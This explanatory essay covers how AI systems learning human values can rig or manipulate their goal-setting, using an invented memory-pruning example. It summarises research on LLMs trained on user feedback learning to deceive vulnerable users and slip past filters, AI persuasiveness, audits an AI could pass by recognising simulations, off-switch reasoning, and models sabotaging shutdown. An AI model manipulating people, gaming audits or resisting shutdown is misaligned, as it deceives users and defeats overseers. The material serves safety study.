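Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change, on average, the goal it ends up with. They call a process uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world, so that the agent's actions affect how much it finds out and nothing else. In symbols, an uninfluenceable process satisfies:

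P(goal | history) = sum over all worlds of P(goal | world) × P(world | history)

The history is everything the agent has done and observed. The first term on the right specifies which goal is correct in each possible world, and the agent cannot change it. The second term is ordinary updating on evidence. The AI that treats replies as evidence about F and L follows this rule.

An agent can still affect the result of an unriggable process, meaning one in which the average goal is the same whatever the agent does. Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is the same whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't change the average. But in a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks only the mother becomes certain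 that banking is the correct career, while one who asks only the father becomes certain that medicine is. No fact about the family can make both correct, so the choice of parent still affects the result.

A chess example shows how much damage this can do. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it benefits if the other side wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the reward, because losing a chess game deliberately is much easier than winning one.

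If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has the same average results as some uninfluenceable one. For the parents who answer independently, though, the matching uninfluenceable process has to include some odd goals, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which no parent would have suggested.

Riggable processes have a worse fault. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career it is aiming for. Asking the father is now better by either career's standard. The child still asks the mother, because it would then score 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, compared with 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that every riggable process leads to it under some relabelling of the goals, which changes the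 goals that go with the answers but keeps the structure the same.

The AI in the memory-pruning example would behave similarly. It gains 2 points from the flattering wording, so it would give up anything less than 2 points to use that wording, even if that loss made the person less happy under both readings. For example, it might take up an hour of her evening with a presentation about fresh experiences.

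### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example with a simulated robot on a grid of 12 squares. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Reaching the money is worth 10 to a banker, and reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. Every step subtracts 0.1 from the total.

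The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it meets. If it meets neither, its goal stays half banker and half doctor. A second agent takes its goal from what the mother would say if someone asked her, whether or not anyone does. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and judged both agents by it.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Score by its own goal | True score | Second agent's score |
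|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but the agent doesn't know on what | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first family, the standard agent already knows that the mother will say "banker", but it still walks to her and back, losing 0.4 on the trip. It does this because its goal changes only when it hears her answer. An AI built this way would interrupt people to have them say what it already knew.

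The agent's avoidance of both parents in the second family is more serious. It knows that either of them would say "doctor", and after hearing that it would score at most 0.7 by its own goal. If it doesn't ask, half of its goal is still banking, so the money counts for 5. With the scores used so far, an AI wouldn't have this incentive to avoid asking about memory pruning, because leaving memories alone scores higher on an even mixture of F and L. If pruning scored more than 12 under F, pruning would score higher on the mixture, and an AI that expected a person to say L would do best by its own goal if it never asked her.

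In the third family, the agent asks the father because he is closer. When his answer differs from the mother's, the agent pursues the wrong career. The "true" scores depend on the researchers' decision to trust the mother, and a designer who trusted the father would get different scores. The agent's mistake is choosing whom to ask by distance. An AI might similarly consult whichever family member was easiest to reach.

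### Judging by what people would have said

The second agent's method works for any learning process. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If someone tells an agent to pursue a goal that was put in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence the goal. If the goal will be put in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write it itself. But the goal can also be defined as whatever people would have put in the envelope then if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it can't learn from that note what people would have written.

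To build such a goal, the designers choose a default behaviour and ask what the learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed it. This question has a definite answer, or at least definite probabilities, in each possible world, so the process is uninfluenceable. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses a similar design. Under the paper's assumptions, such an agent's only reason to interfere with what it learns is to get better information about what the default would have produced.

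For memory pruning, a short interview would be a better default than leaving the AI switched off. The interview would have fixed, plain wording and an interviewer with no stake in the answer. Leaving the AI off can't be the default because nobody would then ask people about a pruned life, and most would never think about one. The AI's goal would be determined by what each person would have said in the interview. The AI could still talk to people in other ways, but it would gain nothing by flattering them.

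This also lets the AI learn what a person would say after a given interview, even if she has no existing view about F and L and there may be no fact about what she meant. The designers then have to defend their choice of interview, because an uninfluenceable goal can still be a bad one. If their plain wording leads many people who would welcome pruning to refuse it, the AI will act on those refusals.

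The main drawback of an uninfluenceable process is that people can't correct it as they go. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process that people can modify at run time is "almost certainly" riggable, since an AI that can affect people can affect their modifications. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent, before they knew which unprecedented lives the AI would make possible. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise that is almost unriggable but easier to specify and revise.

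### When advice starts to fail

In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong considers an AI that can predict people's replies well. It can choose between two questions whose answers it expects to lead to very different goals. By choosing a question, it comes close to choosing its own goal and having people approve it.

He thinks advice can still be useful at this stage. People could give the AI example questions labelled as manipulative or not, and it would prefer questions that resemble the non-manipulative ones. The flattering and plain wordings about pruning could both be examples. When the AI was unsure about a new question, it could propose more examples and ask people whether they were manipulative.

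The AI would also have to ask about those examples without manipulating people, and it would rely on the labels it already has to work out how. Armstrong points out this regress himself. A small mistake in the early labels could affect all the later ones, because the AI would then use slightly manipulative questions to find out what people regard as manipulation.

According to Armstrong, advice fails completely when the AI can get either goal by asking only questions that pass as non-manipulative. The AI can also predict how its questions will affect the labels people give later. People can then no longer teach it anything, because it knows it could have got the opposite lesson. From that point, Armstrong would have the AI use its own judgement to extend human values, with extra caution.

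An AI may not need extraordinary powers to reach this point. In the invented survey of 400 people, the share who chose faded memories ranged from 30% to 65% across four fair wordings of the question. An honest reviewer might approve all four. If the AI can choose among them, and the reply determines its goal, it can raise its expected score from 7.2 to 8.6 without asking a question that anyone would call manipulative.

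But predicting a reply is different from controlling it. A doctor may know that a patient will refuse an operation, and the refusal is still the patient's own. If a person would give the same answer to every fair wording of a question, the AI can't use its predictions to get a different answer unless it goes beyond fair wordings. Armstrong's argument therefore applies mainly to people without stable answers, who are common when the question is about a life nobody has lived.

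### Changing the person

An AI can also get the easy answer, F, by changing the person until F is true. She will then sincerely answer F no matter who interviews her or how they word the question.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first time an AI shows him one, the exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at 100. An AI that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment comes out ahead by the third step, so it converts him.

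The same arithmetic applies to pruning. Suppose a person rates a pruned life at 0 points a month now but would rate it at 10 once she was used to it, and always rates her ordinary life at 6. After three months, pruning totals 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 points and leaving her alone totals 18.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences should count when preferences change. The table applies five of them to pruning.

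| Whose preferences judge the outcome | What the AI does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | Prunes if it plans three or more months ahead | It gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Hers at the end | Prunes | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Hers at the start | Leaves her memories alone | It may ignore a genuine change of mind |
| Those she would have had without the AI | Leaves her memories alone, unless she would have come to want pruning anyway | It can't help her form better preferences than those |
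| All the preferences she could come to have, each of which must find the plan at least as good as inaction | Leaves her memories alone | It may rule out nearly everything |

Judging by a person's original preferences doesn't always stop the AI from changing her. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he doesn't expect it to make him happy. An AI that follows this ambition pushes him to write poetry. Living as a poet makes him hate it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self wanted to be one.

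Making the AI plan over a shorter period doesn't reliably help either. An AI that planned only one month ahead wouldn't prune her memories, because pruning scores 0 in the first month and leaving them alone scores 6. But some kinds of influence raise the score immediately. Carroll and colleagues mention clickbait, which gains attention now but loses a reader's trust later, so planning over a longer period would discourage it.

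Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either allow influence people wouldn't want or are too cautious to be practical. A rule against any influence would also exclude teaching and therapy, which people seek out because they want to change. They find it somewhat reassuring that people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count. But this is reassuring only if helpers have limited power over the people they help, which may not be true of an AI that can edit memories.

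### Evidence from models trained on feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models would learn to exploit this incentive. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from users simulated by other language models, in conversations about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. The model mostly behaved appropriately at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned to deceive and manipulate users when this earned approval.

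In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users and treated almost everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, with mixed results. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, which was harder to detect. When models wrote out their reasoning, they almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user. An AI's explanation of why it chose a wording is therefore poor evidence that it chose fairly.

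The researchers simulated these users and designed some of them to reward bad advice. The results show what training can produce when some users do this, not how often real users do. But the 2% result suggests that such users needn't be common for the problem to arise. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up clicks in 2025 shows that training on real users' approval can cause a milder form of the same problem.

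### How persuasive AI has become

An AI also has to be able to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader without being told whether it was an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

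AI systems moved people's ratings about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them, moved them 8.3 points further. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at increasing how much of a £1 bonus people donated to charity.

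The AI's advantage seemed to come from the amount of information it provided. Its messages averaged 294 words, and it replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

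Suppose an AI persuaded 48% of the people who meant L to say F, and nobody else changed their answer. An otherwise perfect clarifying question would then wrongly prune 24% of all respondents, and its value would fall from 2 to about 0.6.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about opinions, which people can revisit, but less so about pruning, because an AI that acted straight after the conversation would have faded the memories before the persuasion wore off.

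The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about public policy, so the figures may not apply to a trusted assistant discussing someone's own life. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade. Their results show that AI systems can change people's answers, but the evidence that training can encourage this comes mainly from simulated users.

Some influence on answers is useful. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a simple driving game and asked them to compare pairs of routes. People could judge a route by the points it collected or by how close it came to the best possible driving. When the researchers displayed one of these figures beside each route, participants' choices moved towards that standard, although nobody had told them to use it. Changing only the question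 sometimes had a similar effect, but it was statistically significant only for some standards and versions of the game.

The researchers wanted people's answers to fit their learning program's assumptions, and displaying the figures did help the program learn the driving game's real scoring rules. An AI could have an equally good reason to teach people how to answer its questions about happiness. The researchers could check that the help was honest because they knew the game's correct rules, but nobody has a correct answer about F and L to check against.

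### Fixing the wordings in advance

The simplest safeguard is to take the choice of words away from the AI. People write and approve the wordings before the AI knows whom it will ask, and a random draw decides which one each person gets. With the four fair wordings from the invented survey, the AI then gets 7.9 points on average and can't raise this to 8.6 by picking the wording that gives the highest score. The designers can also limit any further explanation to the length and speed a human could manage, although the AI limited this way in the persuasion study was still as effective as a coached debater.

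Even when the wording of the questions is fixed, the AI can influence the answers through when it asks and what it does beforehand. It might ask about songs just after someone has complained of being bored with her music, or spend the previous month recommending articles about living in the present. Having someone else schedule the questions helps with timing, but it doesn't control everything the AI says and does before then. Fixed wording is also a problem when a respondent misunderstands the plan. She needs an explanation that nobody wrote in advance, and whoever provides it has some influence over her reply.

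### A questioner with nothing to gain

A reader's comment on *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes that the part of an AI that decides what to ask and when shouldn't have the same goals as the part that makes other decisions. A separate system could interview people about pruning and receive no extra reward when they say F.

The AI still needs a measure of success. If its designers rewarded it for answers that people repeat later, it could succeed by using a wording that makes everyone say F every time. They could instead reward answers that distinguish between people, for example by predicting who will want to continue after a trial with one song and the return of her memories. However, that measure has the same limits as the trial.

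The questioner also relies on the AI that will act for information, because only that AI knows what it plans to do and what it expects to happen. If the acting AI describes pruning too favorably, even an honest questioner will pass that description on. And if both systems come from the same model, they may share a mistaken idea of what a pruned life is like, even if their rewards differ.

### Asking again independently

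A second interviewer, either a person or a different AI, can repeat the question without seeing the first conversation or its result. This interviewer uses a randomly chosen wording and waits long enough for any persuasion to fade. If 80% of people told the first AI that they meant F and only 30% say so to the second interviewer, the first AI's wording probably produced most of the difference.

The designers could count only the second answer. The AI would then gain nothing by steering the first conversation unless the effect lasted until the second. In the persuasion study, about 85% of the AI's effect had disappeared by the follow-up. But an AI that looks after someone talks to her every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. Preventing the AI from discussing the subject between interviews would reduce this risk.

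Asking again doesn't help if the AI has changed what the person wants. To detect such a change, the second interviewer would need a record of her views from before the AI began to influence her, or a comparison group that had never used it. Even then, a difference wouldn't show whether the AI had manipulated her or helped her think.

### Auditing for cheap answers

An auditor can check whether the answers across many questions lean towards whichever reading is easiest for the AI to satisfy. People may sometimes prefer that reading without being steered, so the auditor has to compare the answers the AI gets with those that independent interviewers get. With 400 replies in each group, chance alone can produce a difference of about 7 percentage points.

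That is precise enough to catch an AI that flatters everyone, but not one that behaves like the model in the 2% experiment. If the AI used the flattering wording on 2% of people and the plain wording on everyone else, the share answering F would rise only from 30% to 31%. The auditor would need about 16,000 replies in each group to distinguish a difference that small from chance. It is more practical to examine separately the people who seem easiest to influence, such as those who rely heavily on the AI or agree with most of what it suggests.

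Auditors can also test the AI directly in simulation. They swap the scores, so that L becomes the easier reading, and have the AI write its questions again. The swap may legitimately change which question is most worth asking, but it shouldn't change how the AI describes a pruned life. If the description becomes gloomier when refusal scores higher, the AI has been slanting its descriptions toward the higher-scoring answer.

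An AI that recognised the simulation could pass this test and still steer real people. Developers could also weaken the audit by training the AI until it passed. The filtered booking assistant stopped telling the lies its filter could detect but found another way to avoid a bad rating. Auditors would therefore have to keep some tests out of training and change them regularly.

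## Acting on answers that conflict or stay unclear

An AI that asks the right people fair questions without steering them may still get conflicting replies. Suppose one person answers three wordings of the question about memory pruning with F, F and L, and she gives the right answer to each wording 70% of the time. The AI has to decide which of her replies were mistakes before it can act.

### Three replies from one person

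If her errors are independent, the chance of getting these three replies is:

if she meant F: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147

if she meant L: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063

The AI thought F and L equally likely beforehand, so the probability of F is now 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063) = 0.7. Pruning has an expected score of 7, higher than the 6 for leaving her memories alone.

Suppose both wordings that produced F mention the fresh song before the lost memory, and this order affects her the same way each time. Her two F replies are then either both right or both wrong, so they count as one reply. That F and her one L cancel out, the probability of F goes back to 0.5, and leaving her memories alone wins by 6 to 5.

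The AI may not know whether the errors are linked. If s is the probability it gave to a link before hearing the replies, the probability of F is (0.7 + 0.3s) / (1 + s). This falls to 0.6 when s is one third, so the AI should leave her memories alone if s is higher than that.

The result also depends on other assumptions about the same three replies. If she said F twice within seconds and L after an evening's thought, the AI might trust the quick replies less. She may also have no preference. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that someone who must choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to an AI, because she may pick at random and reverse herself the next time.

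| What the AI assumes | Probability of F | Pruning's expected score | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her errors are independent | 0.70 | 7.0 | Prune |
| The two F replies share one error | 0.50 | 5.0 | Leave alone |
| Quick replies are 60% reliable, the slow one 80% | 0.36 | 3.6 | Leave alone |
| There was an even chance that she had no preference | 0.32 | 5.9 | Leave alone |
| She usually says the opposite of what she means | 0.30 | 3.0 | Leave alone |

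In the fourth row, pruning scores 5 for someone with no preference, as in the earlier calculation. Nobody would take the last row seriously, but her replies don't rule it out.

### Telling wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They model a person as a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes her biases. An AI sees only the actions. Even if it could predict what she would do in every situation, any reward function would fit her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, so watching her for longer wouldn't help it work out what she wants.

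Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. Applied to the three replies, they would be:

- She wants nothing, and would have said F, F and L whatever she wanted.
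- She wants exactly what she did, which was to say F to two wordings and L to the other.
- She wants the opposite of what she did, and gets it wrong every time.

Each absurd explanation needs little more than a list of her replies. A believable explanation, in which she wants to keep her memories but a description of fresh songs sways her, must also include how strongly it sways her and when. Reversing both her wants and her reasoning in any believable explanation gives another that is about as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the results about absurd explanations for any reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that believable ones are more complex.

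A poker hand illustrates the problem. Alice holds a full house, and only an unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She stays in. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. Either of these opposite motives would explain her choice. Knowing how she reached her decision could show which one she had, but only to someone who could already interpret her thoughts.

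People judge one another's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation, which they call normative assumptions. To call one of the three replies a mistake, an AI would need at least these:

- Her replies are right more often than wrong.
- She doesn't care about the wording itself, so a change caused only by wording is an error.
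- Errors are more likely when she is hurried or tired, or hears a one-sided description.
- Similar wordings tend to cause the same error.

People have to supply the first two. Designers can test the others on familiar questions, where respondents later find out whether they were right.

Many systems that learn from human choices make a simpler assumption, Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β × value of c). A higher β means fewer mistakes. Errors are random and most common when the options are close in value. This assumption can't account for framing effects, because two wordings of the same choice involve the same values. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a person who keeps making the same mistake will mislead a system that assumes errors are random. This happens if the AI counts her two linked F replies separately.

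Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. An AI would then expect hasty answers to be worse and give more weight to considered ones, as in the third row of the table. They think this assumption may avoid the problem of mirror-image explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann had doubted a related idea, partly because it seemed extremely difficult to implement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assumption would help with a rushed answer about pruning, but less when the respondent lacks information that thinking can't provide.

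### Acting while the answer is open

The AI can look for a plan that doesn't depend on how it interprets the replies. The trial described earlier comes close. The AI fades her memories of one song, restores them and then asks for her decision. In that example, she would approve afterwards 90% of the time if she had meant F and 30% if she had meant L.

| Assumption about her three replies | Probability of F before the trial | If she then approves | If she then refuses | Value of the trial |
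|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| One shared error | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.9 |

On both assumptions, the AI should prune her memories if she approves and leave them alone if she refuses, so it doesn't have to work out whether her errors were linked. The trial is worth running even on the assumption that favoured pruning at once. But approval for one song is weak evidence about her other repeated pleasures, so the AI should extend the change in steps and keep each step reversible.

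If the AI can't restore memories, it should do nothing irreversible while the replies conflict. This rules out pruning, but the AI can still look for something that improves her life under both readings. The table adds two such attempts to the original plans, with invented scores.

| Plan | Score under F | Score under L | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune memories | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
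| Leave memories alone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fade only songs she heard alone | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Rest favourite songs for a few months | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Resting the songs makes them fresher and removes no memories, so it is better than leaving things as they are, whichever meaning she intended. Adding this option to the original plans also lowers the value of a perfect answer to the unanswered question about F and L from 2 points to 1.5.

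If the AI hadn't thought of resting the songs, it would have to decide how cautious to be. Fading only the songs she heard alone has a higher average score than leaving her memories unchanged, but its lowest score is worse. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong proposes starting an AI with a deliberately overcautious rule, such as a "smooth minimum", which mostly follows the lowest score but lets the others count a little. The AI could adopt a better-fitting rule as it learned how easily human values are damaged. He warns that an AI that copied people's level of caution would probably not be cautious enough.

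If an AI strictly follows the lowest score, any single reading can block an action, however unlikely that reading is. For example, a reading with a 1% probability, on which any change to someone's routine harms her, would stop the AI from resting the songs. Designers can have the AI ignore very unlikely readings, but they then have to choose a cut-off without knowing which unlikely reading might be right.

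People's answers can conflict even when each person is sure of her own. Suppose 50 residents of a care home mean F and 50 mean L. Pruning everyone's memories would score 500 in total, pruning nobody's would score 600, and letting each resident choose would score 800. Averaging their answers would miss this last option, because it treats a disagreement between people as doubt about a single fact. But individual choice doesn't help a resident whose own answers conflict.

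The AI could also split "happiness" into "contentment" and "looking back with approval" and track each separately, much as Armstrong gave the program that prints "I am happy" its own term. It would then no longer have to work out which one people really meant. The 0.6 threshold, until now the probability of F above which pruning is the better plan, would become the weight that contentment needs relative to approval. People would have to decide on that weight, whereas the AI could revise the probability using evidence. The AI would have to ask someone how much contentment she would give up to keep her past, which is harder to answer than which life is happier. Both parts also have to stay in the AI's goal, or it could freely sacrifice whichever one it left out.

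### What caution withholds

In the care home, leaving memories alone loses 200 points across the 50 residents who would have wanted pruning, so it isn't neutral even though it changes nothing. Neither these residents nor people whose memories an AI wrongly faded are likely to complain, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to whether an AI is too cautious or too bold.

Waiting can also be irreversible. A six-month trial uses up 5% of the time in which someone with ten years to live could benefit, but half of the time for someone with one year. An AI that gave them both the same trial would protect the second person's memories much more carefully than her remaining time. She might reasonably choose a shorter trial.

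People whose lives are going badly also lose more from caution. Suppose a resident takes so little pleasure in anything that her present life scores 2 under both readings, while pruning still scores 10 under F and 0 under L. Pruning is then the better plan if the probability of F is above 0.2. A rule that required the same certainty for everyone would mainly suit people who are already content. But people in distress may also be easier to persuade, so the AI would need to be more careful about how it asks them.

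### When the AI thinks it knows the answer

So far the AI has treated a reply as evidence of what someone meant. If a reply is only evidence, an AI that can predict the reply has no need to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine has reason to let people overrule it. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value, U, to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a score of 0, or announce the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

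If she always chooses what is best for her, waiting never makes the expected result worse, because she stops only harmful actions. The robot's gain from waiting is the smaller of two amounts:

gain = min(average benefit if U > 0 × P(U > 0), average harm if U < 0 × P(U < 0))

Compared with leaving her memories alone, pruning has a U of 4 if she meant F and −6 if she meant L. If F and L are equally likely, the gain is the smaller of 2 and 3, so it is 2, the same as the value of a perfect answer. The gain falls to 0.06 if the AI is 99% sure of F, and to zero if it is certain.

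People make mistakes, which weakens the case for waiting. Suppose she answers correctly 90% of the time. Once the AI is more than about 93% sure of F, it expects to do better by pruning without asking. If it asked and she said L, it would conclude that she was mistaken and prune anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. An AI that knew far more than adults might distrust their judgment in much the same way.

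Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that works out what she wants can always do better than one that follows her literal orders. They also found that the robot does worse if it is wrong about what she cares about or how rational she is, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded from the same research that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her.

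Giving people more information doesn't reliably solve this. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI can each know things the other doesn't. The AI always has reason to defer if the human knows everything the AI knows, but has no reason to if the AI already knows everything the human knows. In cases between these two, better informing the human can make the AI defer less.

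Yudkowsky argues that uncertainty about people's wishes can't keep a powerful AI under their control. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is supposed to learn what people want but has learned badly, and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It doesn't need to let people stop it just because it doesn't know the colour. It can ask, hear "red", and make red paperclips. Similarly, an AI that recognised only feelings as happiness might ask people which songs they wanted to feel new and then fade their memories of those songs, using their answers to pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

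Yudkowsky criticised assistance games, in which an AI tries to serve a person's preferences without knowing them at first. Stuart Russell, who leads the Berkeley centre that developed the idea, replied that such an AI would let people switch it off because it would start with weak beliefs about what they want and narrow them down gradually. He also said that designing a method for learning values is real progress, just as writing a correct algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing them. Yudkowsky agreed that a good method would probably be much simpler than a full list of human values, but objected that if the method is wrong, the AI will follow it to the wrong goal and still have no reason to let anyone stop it.

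They also disagreed about whether anyone could build such a system. Russell pointed out that designers might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents a way to solve larger assistance games and tests it in a user study. It also argues that assistants trained this way could lack the incentive to deceive that training on human approval creates. This is progress on building such systems, but Yudkowsky's main objection is about an AI that has finished learning.

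Russell's argument is strongest while the AI still has a lot to learn. If the goals it considers include the right one and it interprets people's answers correctly, it should end up with that goal, and there would be less need to stop it. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result means it can't learn the correct interpretation from the answers alone. Suppose the AI asks a question in ten similar wordings, each 70% reliable, and hears F every time. If it assumes the errors are independent, it becomes 99.98% sure of F. If the wordings actually all share one error, it should be only 70% sure, and its overconfidence would lead it to dismiss a later refusal as a slip.

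### Whether preferences are the right target

Both sides of that dispute assume that people have a set of preferences for an AI to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI research relies too much on this idea. A preference only ranks one option above another, and leaves out why. Two people might both refuse pruning, one because she treasures what she shared with her sister and the other because she distrusts technology. The first might welcome a device that strengthened her memories, while the second would refuse it, and an AI given only their preferences about pruning couldn't predict this difference.

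Like Spizzirri, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that some values have no common measure. Their example is someone who may have no preference between staying in a democracy at the risk of severe poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps, in which the person judges the options separately by each of her values, combines those judgements where she can, and then acts. In the pruning case, contentment favours one plan and memory favours the other. If she can't combine these judgements, the AI should record a gap in her preferences instead of a probability of 0.5 that she meant F.

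Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected would negotiate those standards. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and accepts that some choices are hard. It helps the person understand their options without pretending to know which is better, and leaves the decision to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that training already relies partly on such standards, since the people who rate an AI's replies usually judge whether the replies are helpful or truthful, not whether they personally like them.

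People are more likely to have a stable answer about how an assistant should treat someone who can't decide than about which life she should choose, because they have long experience of good and bad doctors, carers and advisers, and none of pruned lives. But "a good assistant" can also have conflicting meanings. An AI that offers her pruning every month might be respecting her right to change her mind, or pestering her.

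### A right to be asked

Respect for autonomy, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include in their standard, can be a reason to ask someone even when her answer is predictable, because her answer can give permission and a prediction can't. Someone who takes a friend's car without asking wrongs the friend even if she would have said yes. On this view, a person's refusal has authority in matters of her own life, as Mill thought, whether or not the AI learns anything from it.

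It is hard to give a refusal this authority by adding a penalty to the AI's scores. If overriding her subtracts 100 points, the AI will still do it when it expects to gain 101. Benavoli and colleagues consider the same problem with shutdown instructions and propose a strict order of priority. The AI first compares plans by whether they obey the instruction, and uses other scores only to choose between plans that do. If the same order applied to pruning, no amount of expected contentment could outweigh a refusal.

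Such an AI might still avoid asking if it expected her to refuse. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about respecting people's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to dodging their orders, because an order expresses what they want. The same would apply to avoiding asking them a question. But this protects people only if the AI already cares about respecting them, and current models don't always follow an instruction that is supposed to take priority. In experiments that Benavoli and colleagues describe, models including GPT-5 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the order to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is meant to outrank a user's messages.

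If the AI is right to be 99% sure of F and she answers correctly 90% of the time, asking her and obeying the answer loses an average of 0.34 points, mostly because she sometimes refuses something she would have wanted. But if the AI is overconfident and the true probability of F is 0.7, asking gains an average of 1.34 points. Asking is therefore better on average if there is more than about a one in five chance that the AI is overconfident in this way. The AI can't be trusted to estimate that chance, since the same faulty assumptions could affect its estimate. Someone who believes people have a right to be asked would accept the loss even if the chance were much smaller.

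The right doesn't require the AI to ask about everything. A person can let it choose her music by predicting what she would like, and withdraw that permission if it chooses badly. She couldn't reliably withdraw permission for pruning, because she might no longer remember enough to object. The AI should therefore ask her before pruning, even if it is almost certain what she will say.
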